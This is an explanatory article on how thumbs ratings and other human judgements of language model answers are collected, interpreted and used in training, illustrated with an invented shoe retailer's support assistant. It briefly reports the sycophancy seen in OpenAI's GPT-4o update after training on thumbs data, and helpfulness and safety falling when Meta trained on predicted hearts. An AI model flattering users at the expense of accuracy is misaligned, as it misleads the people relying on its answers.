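# Human Ratings of Language Model Answers: Thumbs Up, Thumbs Down, and What They Measure

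## What a thumbs rating is and how it is used

A thumbs rating is an up or down judgement of one answer from a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The thumbs usually appear as two small icons next to the chatbot's reply. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) inspected 40 popular products with generative AI features and found that 32 asked users for feedback, most commonly through thumbs. Companies also pay people to judge answers in bulk, away from the product. Both kinds of judgement influence which models a company releases and how it trains the next ones.

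A language model learns patterns from a very large collection of text. It writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, selecting each from those that the patterns make likely. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, often with an answer key. Developers can use one to score a model on thousands of exam questions without anyone reading the output. But *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks mostly cover narrow tasks with clear correct answers, while models in real products handle open-ended requests, where success depends on the context.

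Suppose a shopper asks an online retailer's support assistant, "Can I return shoes I have worn once?" The retailer did not build the underlying model; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that one company's customer service chatbot may run on another company's model. The retailer is therefore the customer, meaning the organisation for which a developer has configured the system, and the shopper is a user. The retailer takes back unworn shoes within 30 days, and worn shoes only if they are faulty. The correct answer is therefore no, unless the shoes have a fault, but the rest of the reply has no single correct version. A good reply might run to one sentence or five, apologise or get straight to the point, and ask what is wrong with the shoes or link to the returns form. No answer key can list every acceptable wording, so somebody has to read the reply and judge it.

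### Annotators and users

The rater can be an annotator or a user. An annotator is someone a company assigns or pays to judge answers, usually under written guidelines on what to judge and how. A user is someone who came to the product for their own purposes and may click a thumb on the reply they received.

The annotator did not ask the question and has no stake in the outcome. If the guidelines include the retailer's returns policy, the annotator can check the reply against it before moving on to the next reply in the batch. The shopper does have a stake, but has no rating instructions and probably does not know the policy, since that was the reason for asking. The shopper can also choose not to rate the reply.

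In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) argue for listening to users because expert annotators who follow predefined guidelines may not share the priorities of people who use a chatbot every day. They also acknowledge that user feedback is sparse, has only two values and is occasionally given in bad faith. On Meta's chatbot, users could attach a heart to a reply they loved, and about 0.1% of the model's messages received one.

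Even when few users rate answers, the ratings can add up to a lot of data. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, uses 42,857 thumbs-rated samples from each of October and November 2024. The thumbs-up rate, which is thumbs up as a share of all thumbs given, was 75.7% in October and 73.4% in November. The paper warns that people who click are a self-selected group, and that the conversations they rate may differ systematically from ordinary ones. If 200 shoppers rate the retailer's assistant and 150 of them choose thumbs up, the rate is 75%, even if thousands of others left without rating it. Annotators judge every answer in their batch, so their thumbs-up rate leaves none out, and it is not comparable to the rate from users even when the two are equal.

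### One answer at a time, or two

An absolute rating is a judgement of one answer on its own. The simplest kind is a thumbs up or thumbs down, and a score on a scale is another. An annotator might give a thumbs up to the reply "No, we only take back unworn shoes, unless they are faulty". On a five-point scale, the annotator might give it four because it is correct but does not explain how to report a fault.

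In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The annotator might see that same reply beside a second one: "Sorry, we can't accept shoes that have been worn. If yours have a fault, fill in this form and we'll arrange a return." The annotator prefers the second. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons its answers win, taken over many comparisons.

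Comparisons and thumbs ratings give different information. If both replies had promised a refund that the retailer does not give, the comparison would still have produced a winner. With thumbs ratings, an annotator who knew the policy could have marked both as bad. But if both replies deserve a thumbs up, the ratings don't show which one the retailer should prefer.

### What developers do with the results

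Developers use ratings to compare models before release, to monitor a product once it is live, and to train models further.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company compares a new version of ChatGPT with the old one. After other checks, including safety checks, the company runs an A/B test, an experiment in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one. Staff then look at each group's total thumbs up and thumbs down, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. This comparison can be useful even if the thumbs-up rate means little on its own. If the two groups are alike and see the same buttons, the habits of people who click should affect both rates about equally, so a difference between the rates is evidence that users like one model more than the other.

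Meta also tried to forecast A/B test results before any user saw the new version. Han and colleagues trained a second model to estimate how likely a reply was to receive a heart. They then ran candidate chatbots on a fixed set of 10,000 requests and averaged the estimates. Across ten past versions, these averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that the A/B tests later recorded, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They advise combining the forecast with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety rather than using it alone, because it mainly captures a positive tone.

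After release, developers use ratings to monitor the product. A sudden rise in thumbs down after an update is a reason to look for a fault. Of the 19 practitioners whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed about evaluating products built on language models, 17 collected user feedback, commonly including thumbs ratings in the product. Six of them doubted how much such simple signals could tell them. One, who worked on legal document analysis, explained that legal research can go wrong in very specific ways, and a two-way signal cannot identify which one occurred. Van der Maden and colleagues report that some teams therefore add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction. The retailer would have the same problem. A cluster of thumbs down on replies about worn shoes could mean that the assistant is misstating the policy, that the link to the form is broken, or that the assistant is working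 correctly but shoppers dislike the policy.

Thumbs ratings can also be used in training, though this is the use that people clicking a thumb are least likely to have in mind. In reinforcement learning, developers give the model a request, let it write responses, score them, and adjust the model's internal numbers slightly so that responses like the high-scoring ones become more likely and responses like the low-scoring ones less likely. They repeat this many times. When the scores are based on people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

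People cannot click fast enough to score every response in such a process, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would have clicked. Meta used its predictor of hearts as a reward model as well as for forecasting. Han and colleagues trained it on a million replies with and without hearts. They raised the share with hearts to 10% because the natural rate would have left the model very few positive examples to learn from. They then trained the chatbot to produce replies that scored well on predicted hearts and on two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, which they had trained on annotators' pairwise choices. In a live test with at least a million requests per version, the version trained with the most weight on predicted hearts received 28% more hearts than one trained without them. A version with a third of that weight received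 9.7% more.

So training on clicks can change a model's behavior quite strongly. But in the same experiment, scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further in the one that gained the most hearts. OpenAI also added thumbs data to the training of an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025, and withdrew the update within days for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

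A developer can also train on thumbs ratings without a separate reward model. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes two such methods, KTO from 2024 and BCO from 2025, which learn from single answers rated thumbs up or thumbs down. In BCO, an answer scores high if the model being trained is more likely to produce it than the starting version was. Training raises this score for answers with a thumbs up and lowers it for answers with a thumbs down. Neither method needs pairs of answers to the same request, which suits data from a live product, where a user normally sees and rates one reply.

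One click may serve several of these purposes. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user of the consumer versions of Claude clicks a thumb, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years. It may use the feedback to analyse how well the service works, conduct research and train models.

### Reliability and validity

All of these uses treat the click as a measurement, and social scientists have long tested measurements for reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid to the extent that it captures what it is meant to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies both ideas to the evaluation of machine-written text, using a framework from political science that sets out the steps from a loose idea to a number. For the retailer, the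 loose idea is "a good answer". A precise definition might be "states the returns policy correctly and tells the shopper what to do next". The measure is a thumb from an annotator who has read the guidelines, and the score is the click.

Errors can enter anywhere along this path. Some are random, such as when an annotator misreads a word or judges more harshly at the end of a long shift. These make results less consistent, and so less reliable, but they tend to cancel out over many ratings. Systematic errors push results in the same direction every time. They reduce validity, and collecting more ratings of the same kind does not remove them. For example, Meta's predictor of hearts sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal.

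Researchers often gauge reliability by agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same answer the same judgement, and they can use statistical formulas to allow for agreement by chance. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, treat reliability as a precondition for validity, because if annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not fit the material. But good agreement does not guarantee validity, since two annotators can share a prejudice and both be mistaken.

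Annotators can easily agree on a rating that is wrong. Suppose the invented retailer's assistant answers the question about worn shoes, "Yes, of course! You can return them within 30 days using the form in your account." Two annotators are told to judge whether the reply is clear, polite and helpful, but nobody gives them the returns policy. Both have bought from shops that accept shoes after a single wearing, so they believe the reply and click thumbs up. They would probably do the same next week, and a hundred more annotators with the same experience of shops would probably agree with them. All of them would be wrong, because this retailer takes back worn shoes only if they are faulty. The shopper may well click thumbs up too, and discover the mistake only when the retailer sends the shoes back.

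The annotators are less at fault here than what the retailer gave them to work with, and according to Chehbouni and colleagues, such gaps are also common in research. They cite a review of twenty years of human evaluations of machine-written text, which found that researchers defined their criteria inconsistently, or sometimes not at all, and often gave annotators vague instructions. Human judgement is the usual standard for checking automatic evaluation methods, so its flaws carry over to whatever developers calibrate against it.

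The two thumbs on the wrong reply reflected its clarity and friendliness, both annotators' assumptions about how shops treat worn shoes, and the fact that nobody had asked them to check the policy. But a thumbs up looks the same whichever of these produced it. What the rater is judging can also be unclear. When Frik and colleagues showed people a pair of thumbs below some AI-generated content, participants disagreed about whether the icons referred to that content or to the feature as a whole. When someone clicks thumbs up, what have we learned about the answer, the rater, and the question the rater was asked?

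## What raters are asked and shown

The same answer can get a thumbs up in one rating task and a thumbs down in another, even from the same person. The task's designer decides how much text the rater judges at once, how the question is worded, which buttons are available, what the guidelines require, what else is on the screen, and whether the rater knows who or what wrote the answer.

### How much the rater judges at once

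A rater can judge a sentence, a whole answer, one turn of a conversation or the entire conversation. Suppose the invented retailer's assistant correctly tells the shopper that worn shoes can be returned only if they are faulty. The shopper replies that a sole has come loose, and the assistant repeats the policy. When the shopper asks again, the assistant links to the form for faulty goods. A rater who judges each turn might give the three replies a thumbs up, a thumbs down and a thumbs up, while one who judges the whole conversation gives a single rating and must decide whether the link makes up for the unhelpful second reply.

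Rating parts of a response makes it easier to find the fault. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters highlighted the passages they liked or disliked in two responses and gave a reason for each in a pop-up window. They then gave reasons for liking or disliking each response as a whole, and chose between the two. This takes much longer than a click, but a rater could mark a correct sentence about the policy as good and a broken link as bad, which a single thumbs up or thumbs down doesn't allow.

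The unit being rated can affect agreement too. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) tested this with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Eight users worked through 30 set tasks. For half of the tasks they rated each response by itself, and for the other half they rated the interaction so far after every turn. Annotators then did the same. For single responses, three annotators' ratings correlated at 0.94 with one another, and their average correlated at 0.76 with the users' ratings. For the interaction so far, the correlations fell to 0.26 and 0.36. One plausible reason is that each annotator had to decide how much an earlier mistake still counted. But most of the tasks came from areas where a request fits into one turn, and a response to a short voice command is probably easier to judge than a long chatbot answer.

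An average of single-turn ratings does not always match a rating of the whole conversation. *User Response and Sentiment Prediction for Automatic Dialogue Evaluation* (2021) found that such averages matched outside annotators' ratings of whole conversations reasonably well, but not the ratings of the people who had taken part. The annotators could reread the transcript, while the participants had spoken with the system and could forget what happened earlier. Later turns also had more influence on the overall score. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) raises a related concern that programmers' frustration with chatbots can build up over several turns in a way that separate scores miss.

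A rater can also read the whole conversation but judge only part of it. Under the guidelines included with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset of human comparisons between AI answers, annotators judged only the assistant's final answer, taking into account everything before it. By that rule, the assistant in the shoe conversation would get credit for finally linking to the form and would not lose credit for its earlier failure.

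### The wording of the question

In one test in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), people read two chatbot conversations and answered, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The question suits a chatbot meant for company, but the retailer's shopper wants a short conversation, so an excellent support assistant could easily lose this comparison.

Two wordings of a question can get different answers even when they mean the same thing. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) cites survey research on this going back to 1981. In its own experiment, with language models as annotators, rearranging the clauses of an instruction shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, while swapping in synonyms made little difference. People may not be sensitive to the same changes, but the survey findings are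 reason enough to test a question on a few raters before using it on thousands of answers.

According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a rating can reflect the question's framing or the rater's interpretation of it. Sometimes the rater has no settled view and answers almost at random. According to the paper, these problems are likely to be less common when one response is clearly better, and more common when the judgement is ambiguous or depends on values. Careful wording therefore matters most when neither response is clearly better.

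The question "Is this good?" leaves raters to decide almost entirely for themselves what "good" means. The retailer could replace it with three narrower questions. The table applies them to two replies to "Can I return shoes I have worn once?"

| Question | "No, we only take back unworn shoes, unless they are faulty." | "Yes, of course! You can return them within 30 days using the form in your account." |
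|---|---|---|
| Does everything in the reply match the returns policy shown below? | Up | Down |
| Does the reply tell the shopper what to do next? | Down | Up |
| Does the reply sound friendly rather than curt? | Down | Up |

The first reply is accurate but abrupt, and it gives no next step. If the retailer asked "Is this good?", one rater could give it a thumbs up for accuracy and another a thumbs down for tone, and the retailer would see only that they disagreed. If it asked the narrower questions instead, the raters might agree on all three.

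On a simple count, the reply that promises a return the retailer will refuse wins by two thumbs to one. As part of defining a good answer for its business, the retailer also has to decide which question matters most.

The annotators in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) also answered separate questions. They compared two responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety, then on overall quality, and wrote two or three sentences to explain each choice. The overall comparison provides a single winner for anyone who needs one, and the separate comparisons record when a response won on naturalness but lost on truthfulness.

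### The buttons

A task that offers only "A is better" and "B is better" forces raters to choose even when two answers are equally good or equally bad. OpenAI encouraged ties when it collected ratings for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), annotators first scored each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the outputs for the same request and could give similar ones the same rank.

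*HelpSteer3-Preference* had no button for a tie. Annotators could choose "slightly better", "better" or "much better", and under the guidelines, those who thought the responses were tied had to slightly prefer the shorter one. Some of the "slightly better" verdicts may therefore mean only that one answer was shorter. Anyone who trains a model on those verdicts without reading the guidelines could mistake the tie-breaking rule for a human preference for brevity. Annotators did have a "neither response is valid" button for pairs in which both answers were very poor. If both of the retailer's replies promised a forbidden refund, an annotator could use this button instead of picking a winner.

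Unlike a tie, an "unsure" button lets annotators report that they don't know enough to rate an answer. An annotator who doesn't know the returns policy can't tell whether to choose up or down. Without the button, the annotator guesses, and the guess looks the same as an informed rating.

Live products usually offer simpler options. Frik and colleagues examined how well these options work in an October 2026 study for the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and eBay. Of the 40 products they studied, 32 collected feedback, often following the two-way vote with a list of reasons or a comment box. Nearly all of these 32 asked for negative feedback, but fewer asked for positive feedback, or they asked for less detail about it.

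The researchers then had 24 eBay experts, from designers to lawyers, each rate the feedback tools of three products on 11 points, such as whether the feedback button was easy to find and the wording was clear. Finally, they built a prototype and tested it in hour-long video interviews with 13 people who bought or sold on eBay. Each participant imagined that an AI feature had gone wrong, for example by giving an inaccurate or offensive response, and showed how they would report it.

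Participants readily used the thumbs to report an unhelpful or irrelevant response. But when the problem seemed serious or technical, some of them at first ignored the thumbs and searched the menus for a way to report it or contact support. They were especially likely to do this if they thought a thumb only recorded a vote and didn't open a form. If real users do the same, a company that counts thumbs down could miss some of its worst failures.

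The disagreement over whether a thumb applies to the content or the whole feature became more complicated when a response combined text and product listings. Some participants then thought the thumbs applied only to the listings. If the retailer's assistant explains the returns policy correctly and then recommends shoes the user dislikes, a thumbs down might be about the shoes.

The alternatives to thumbs did worse. Participants were unsure what a five-star scale was rating and thought it too fine-grained for the purpose. One said it had "too many shades of gray". A text link was easier to miss and did not allow a quick vote. Some people were unsure how a flag beside the thumbs differed from a thumbs down.

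Most participants liked having a list of reasons to pick from, but the labels affected what they reported. They tended to read "unsafe" as physical danger, not harassment or bullying. Experts had trouble telling "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". In one version, most participants did not realise they could choose several reasons, so a tally of reasons would have left out some of the problems they noticed. Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs and labelling them to show what they apply to. They also recommend adding six to eight optional reasons (including "Other"), a comment box and a separate route for reporting serious problems.

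The study is more useful for finding possible misunderstandings than for estimating how common they are. The products were free, popular and available in English. All the experts worked at eBay, and the 13 participants were American eBay users aged 36 to 70 who responded to imagined problems. The researchers changed parts of the prototype between interviews. They did not test whether a better design would change the thumbs-up rate on a live product, where few users click. An eBay grant supported two of the four authors, and the other two work for eBay. The company also edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. The researchers from outside eBay planned, ran and analysed the user tests to reduce the risk of bias.

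### Guidelines and worked examples

The most important part of an annotator's guidelines is often the rule for what to do when two good qualities conflict, as they did in the retailer's table.

OpenAI asked its InstructGPT annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but generally to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, evaluators could still favour an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless it concerned a high-stakes matter such as medical or legal advice. If two outputs were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, annotators gave the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the end user.

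Suppose one of the retailer's replies only states the policy, and does so correctly. Another states the policy, explains how to describe a fault and links to the form, but says that refunds take three days when they take five. An annotator could reasonably prefer the second reply under OpenAI's exception, because it is much more helpful, the error is small and the stakes are low. If a reply about a loan application contained a similar error, the exception would not apply and the annotator should prefer the shorter, accurate reply. The exception also doesn't cover the reply that wrongly promises to take back worn shoes, because it answers the shopper's question incorrectly.

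The 2025 guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* ranked overall helpfulness first, then correctness and completeness, then clarity. Annotators had already considered correctness when scoring helpfulness, so it counted towards both of the first two criteria. Within correctness, following the user's instructions came before factual accuracy. Length and complexity normally counted only as tie-breakers.

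This order did not include safety. Annotators skipped any request for unsafe content, as well as requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, even when the user said it was for a novel. OpenAI's annotators had to weigh harm against other qualities, whereas the HelpSteer3 guidelines kept most such conflicts out of the data. Doing well on the HelpSteer3 comparisons is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles dangerous requests.

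Worked examples can settle questions that a general rule like "prefer the more accurate response" leaves open, such as whether to judge accuracy by the number of errors or by their importance. In one example from the HelpSteer3 guidelines, the user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. The first response correctly names Spain but gets the date and the city wrong. The second gets both of those right but names England. Annotators should prefer the first, even though it has more errors, because the user asked for the winner.

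The HelpSteer3 annotators also wrote a short reason for each preference, which gives some evidence of how guidelines affect what people notice. In comparisons of code, 38% of the reasons contained words about length or detail, against 31% for general requests. The dataset's creators think this is because the coding guidelines included checking whether the code had enough explanatory comments. The difference might also come from the code itself, since nobody gave the same answers to annotators with different guidelines. A reward model trained only on the coding comparisons did poorly on two coding benchmarks. The creators suspect this is because the benchmarks rewarded only correct code, while their annotators also considered comments and style.

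Instructions about how to explain a rating can change the reasons raters appear to have for it. Words associated with correctness appeared in 68% of the reasons in an earlier version of the dataset and 49% in the later one. The new guidelines limited annotators to one or two sentences, which made the average reason less than half as long, so the drop does not mean they had stopped caring about correctness.

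Guidelines also have to be easy to find. In *Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*, Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues watched 20 people rate language model output at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS. Many missed the definitions of the criteria, which appeared only when they held the cursor over a small icon for a moment. Clicking the icon instead sent raters back to the top of the page.

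The researchers redesigned one of the four rating tasks and tested it with five new people. They added an introductory page, made the definitions open with a click, and kept the text visible while people scrolled through the questions. They also gave every scale the same labels, from disagreement to agreement, and asked people to explain their decisions in the comment boxes.

The five people who used the new version filled in comment boxes 130% more often than the five who had used the old one, and wrote an average of 177 words instead of 52. They also chose the middle of the five-point scale less often, 33 times instead of 59. Each person rated eight texts on ten criteria, so the share of middle ratings fell from about 15% to 8%. The intraclass correlation, a standard measure of consistency between raters, rose from 0.965 to 0.975. People took 16 minutes longer on average, which Mertsiotaki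 and colleagues attribute mainly to the time spent writing comments and reading definitions.

The increase in comments is large, and the new instruction is a likely cause. The evidence for better ratings is much weaker. Consistency was already close to its maximum of 1, and with five people in each group, one unusual rater could account for a difference of 0.01. The new scale labels could explain the fall in middle ratings even if people judged no more carefully. Because the researchers changed many things at once, the results do not show which change had which effect. Two of the five people still had trouble finding the definitions.

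### Context and reference material

Clear guidelines help little if raters cannot tell whether an answer is true. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine before finding out which ones were correct. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, a statistically significant but tiny difference.

The HelpSteer3 annotators could use a search engine to check claims, but that might not help people rating the retailer's assistant. The raters in the earlier example mistakenly relied on their memory of other shops' returns policies, and a search could easily lead them to the same mistake. The retailer would do better to show its own policy next to each reply.

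Raters may also need to know about the user's situation. *Contextualized Evaluations* (2024) examined requests too vague to have one best answer, and gave some evaluators follow-up questions and answers about what the user needed. This context could change how often evaluators agreed and which model won more comparisons. Agreement was considerably higher when one response met more of the stated needs than the other. The context also helped evaluators rely less on superficial features.

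If the retailer's rater sees only the question "Can I return shoes I have worn once?", the reply "No, we only take back unworn shoes, unless they are faulty" looks fine. If the rater also sees that the shopper has just written "The heel snapped on the first day", the same reply looks careless because it begins with "No" when this shopper can return the shoes.

### Hiding who wrote the answer

Raters' opinions of an author can affect their ratings of the text. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared literary passages written by humans and by AI. They chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time when the labels were correct, and 61.5% of the time when the AI's passage was labelled as human writing.

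Telling raters who wrote a text does not always change their ratings much. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), labelling a text as written by a human or an AI had a small effect on ratings of its quality, while the actual author had a much larger effect. Texts by the language model averaged 4.05 and those by humans 3.46, and the model's texts were rated higher whichever label they carried.

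Both experiments compared humans with AI, so they do not show how much raters favour one AI company over another. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) found that false model names could completely reverse a ranking, but its judges were language models. Still, hiding the names takes almost no effort in an annotation task, where annotators can compare "Response 1" with "Response 2". It is harder in a live product, because a shopper rating a retailer's assistant knows which retailer it belongs to and may already have an opinion of that retailer.

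## How a judgement becomes a thumb up or down

After forming an opinion of an answer, a rater still has to decide whether it deserves a thumbs up. Two people can agree that the reply "No, we only take back unworn shoes, unless they are faulty" is accurate but abrupt, and still click different thumbs because one expects more from a support assistant. Psychologists and test designers model this step simply, with a number for each answer's quality and a number for how much quality each rater requires.

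### The threshold model

Call the quality that raters perceive in an answer q, and a rater's threshold t. A perfectly consistent rater would click thumbs up whenever q was above t and thumbs down whenever it was below. Real people vary from one reading to the next, so the model adds a random amount to q each time someone reads the answer. If these random amounts follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, the chance that the total ends up above t is:

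chance of thumbs up = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q − t)))

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. An answer exactly at the threshold has a 50% chance of a thumbs up. Each extra unit of q multiplies the odds (the chance of a thumbs up divided by the chance of a thumbs down) by about 2.7. Only the gap between q and t affects the result, so the zero point of the scale can be set anywhere.

The idea of a threshold comes from signal detection theory. In *A Decision-Making Theory of Visual Detection* (1954), Wilson Tanner and John Swets studied people watching for faint flashes of light. They separated how well an observer could detect a flash from how much evidence the observer wanted before reporting one. The formula has the same form as the one the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch applied to exam results in *Probabilistic Models for Some Intelligence and Attainment Tests* (1960). *Evaluating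 LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) describes the Rasch model as one in which the chance that someone gets a test question right depends on their ability minus the question's difficulty. For thumbs ratings, the answer replaces the person taking the test and the rater replaces the question, so a strict rater works like a hard question.

The table gives the chance of a thumbs up for answers of different quality and for three raters.

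| Perceived quality (q) | Lenient rater (t = −1) | Middling rater (t = 0) | Strict rater (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% | 73% |
| 3 | 98% | 95% | 88% |
| 4 | 99% | 98% | 95% |

In the top row, the lenient rater approves of the answer 73% of the time and the strict rater 27% of the time, although both see the same quality. A thumb therefore depends on both the quality of the answer and the strictness of the rater. In the table, 73% appears three times, for three answers of different quality.

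Mixing strict and lenient raters can also rank a worse answer above a better one. Suppose the retailer sends a reply with a quality of 1 to strict raters and a reply with a quality of 0 to lenient ones. The better reply gets a thumbs-up rate of 50% and the worse one 73%.

### The ceiling

In the middling rater's column, raising an answer's quality from 0 to 1 lifts the thumbs-up rate from 50% to 73%. Raising it from 3 to 4, also one point, lifts the rate only from 95% to 98%. This ceiling effect occurs because the rate has little room to rise once nearly everyone approves.

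Small differences in the rate are also harder to distinguish from chance. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously when it is at least twice its standard error. For the expected difference to reach that threshold, the retailer would need about 34 ratings of each version for the improvement from 0 to 1, and about 290 for the improvement from 3 to 4. A developer whose assistant already gets 95% thumbs up could make it much better and see almost no change in the rate.

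Stricter raters help here, because they can still reject a good answer. For a rater with a threshold of 3, the improvement from 3 to 4 lifts the thumbs-up rate from 50% to 73%. The retailer could get a similar effect by asking raters a more demanding question, such as whether the reply needs no changes, or by testing the assistant on harder requests.

### Estimating and removing strictness

If raters differ in strictness, the retailer can estimate the differences and adjust for them. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to Linacre's work in 1989. For thumbs, the model sets the logarithm of the odds of a thumbs up equal to the quality of the answer, minus the strictness of the rater, minus the difficulty of the question put to the rater. The model separates strictness from difficulty because even a lenient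 rater may give fewer thumbs up when asked "Is this reply complete?" than when asked "Is this reply polite?" A computer then searches for the values that make the recorded clicks most probable.

The retailer can measure how much stricter one rater is than another, without knowing how good the replies were, by looking at the replies on which the two disagree. Under the model, if the raters click independently, the odds that the lenient rater gave the thumbs up are exp(t of the strict rater − t of the lenient rater). The quality of the reply cancels out. With thresholds of −1 and 1, the odds are exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1. If these two raters disagree on 84 replies, the lenient one should have clicked thumbs up on about 74 of them, whether the replies were mostly good or mostly bad. The retailer can work backwards from such a count to the difference in strictness. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*,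 a textbook chapter, lists this kind of independence from reply quality, known as specific objectivity, among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status in measurement.

The calculation requires both raters to have judged some of the same replies. Suppose one team rates only the old assistant and approves 50% of its replies, while another team rates only the new assistant and approves 73%. The new assistant may be one unit better, or the second team may be one unit more lenient, and collecting more ratings in the same way would not show which explanation is right. Two raters with no replies in common can still be compared through a third. If Ana and Ben have rated some of the same replies, and so have Ben and Carla, the retailer can compare Ana with Carla through Ben.

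In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) give three to five annotators per answer as an example of suitable repetition, but warn that this is not enough if separate groups of raters never judge the same answers. If every rater judges every answer with the same question, counting thumbs up ranks the answers in the same order as the statistical model's estimates. Correction therefore matters most when each rater sees only some of the answers, as is usually the case in large annotation projects.

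Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried the method on ratings that OpenAI had collected for research on summarising text. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles on four qualities, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models, with human-written summaries and each article's opening sentences for comparison. Three raters were consistently lenient and three others mostly strict. In the raw averages, a model called T5 ranked highest among the language models. After correction, two models that OpenAI had trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries. One of the two happened to have been scored by strict raters who tended to avoid the ends of the scale.

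The new ranking is weak evidence about the models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the ratings of each source separately, because a version that included the source as a further factor could not produce usable estimates. Separate fits do not necessarily share a zero point, so some of the changes in the ranking may come from the method. They call the work a proof of concept. It shows how much the correction could matter, and it identified one rater whose scores were unusual enough to review.

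Individual ratings remain imprecise even after a good correction. Cong and colleagues fitted a many-facet Rasch model to scores that three experts and five crowd workers had given to 1,600 summaries. The model allowed for the quality of each summary, the strictness of each rater, the criterion and the steps of the five-point scale. Its predictions were still typically off by 0.89 points (root mean square error). But it could distinguish better summaries from worse ones quite reliably, because each summary had many scores.

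The same method can compare people with automated raters. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to judgements of hate speech by nine language models and found that the models differed systematically from human raters in strictness. If the retailer replaces some of its annotators with a language model, the thumbs-up rate could change even if the replies stay the same.

### Several qualities in one click

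The threshold model assumes that all raters judge the same quality. So if one reply has a higher q than another, every rater, however strict, should be more likely to approve of it.

Ratings of the retailer's abrupt but accurate reply and its friendly but false one can easily break this rule. This happens when one rater checks the policy and approves only of the accurate reply, while another attends to tone and approves only of the friendly one. A difference in strictness can't explain this pattern, but the software will still produce estimates. Each reply has one thumbs up and each rater has given one, so the model would estimate that the raters are equally strict and that the replies are equally good, even though one is false.

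*Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* describes one way around the problem, which is to sort annotators into groups that seem to judge by the same trait and give each group its own scale. The method also estimates how closely each annotator's labels follow that trait and where their thresholds lie. The basic Rasch model has no such measure of closeness, so someone who clicks at random can look like an attentive rater of average strictness. The paper uses texts that people had labelled as racist or not, a judgement on which whole groups may differ. For the retailer, asking the narrower questions about accuracy and tone would be simpler.

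### Thresholds that move

A rater's threshold may change after the retailer estimates it. Tiredness, a bad mood or a run of poor answers could plausibly move it. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), raters may change during an assessment and let earlier cases affect later ones.

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled text from research papers, partly according to whether they found it annoying. One annotator labelled 5.6% of the most recent items annoying in one batch and 10.0% in another, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, which looks more like a different standard on each day than a gradual loss of patience, although the study cannot identify the cause. Because the items appeared in random order, the shift should have affected all kinds of text about equally. The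 retailer could similarly protect its comparisons by mixing replies from the old and new assistants in every batch.

Expectations can also rise over months. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. Voters could pick the better answer, declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. A voter who marks both as bad has to judge them against a threshold, which has little effect when the voter picks the better answer, because that only requires comparing the two.

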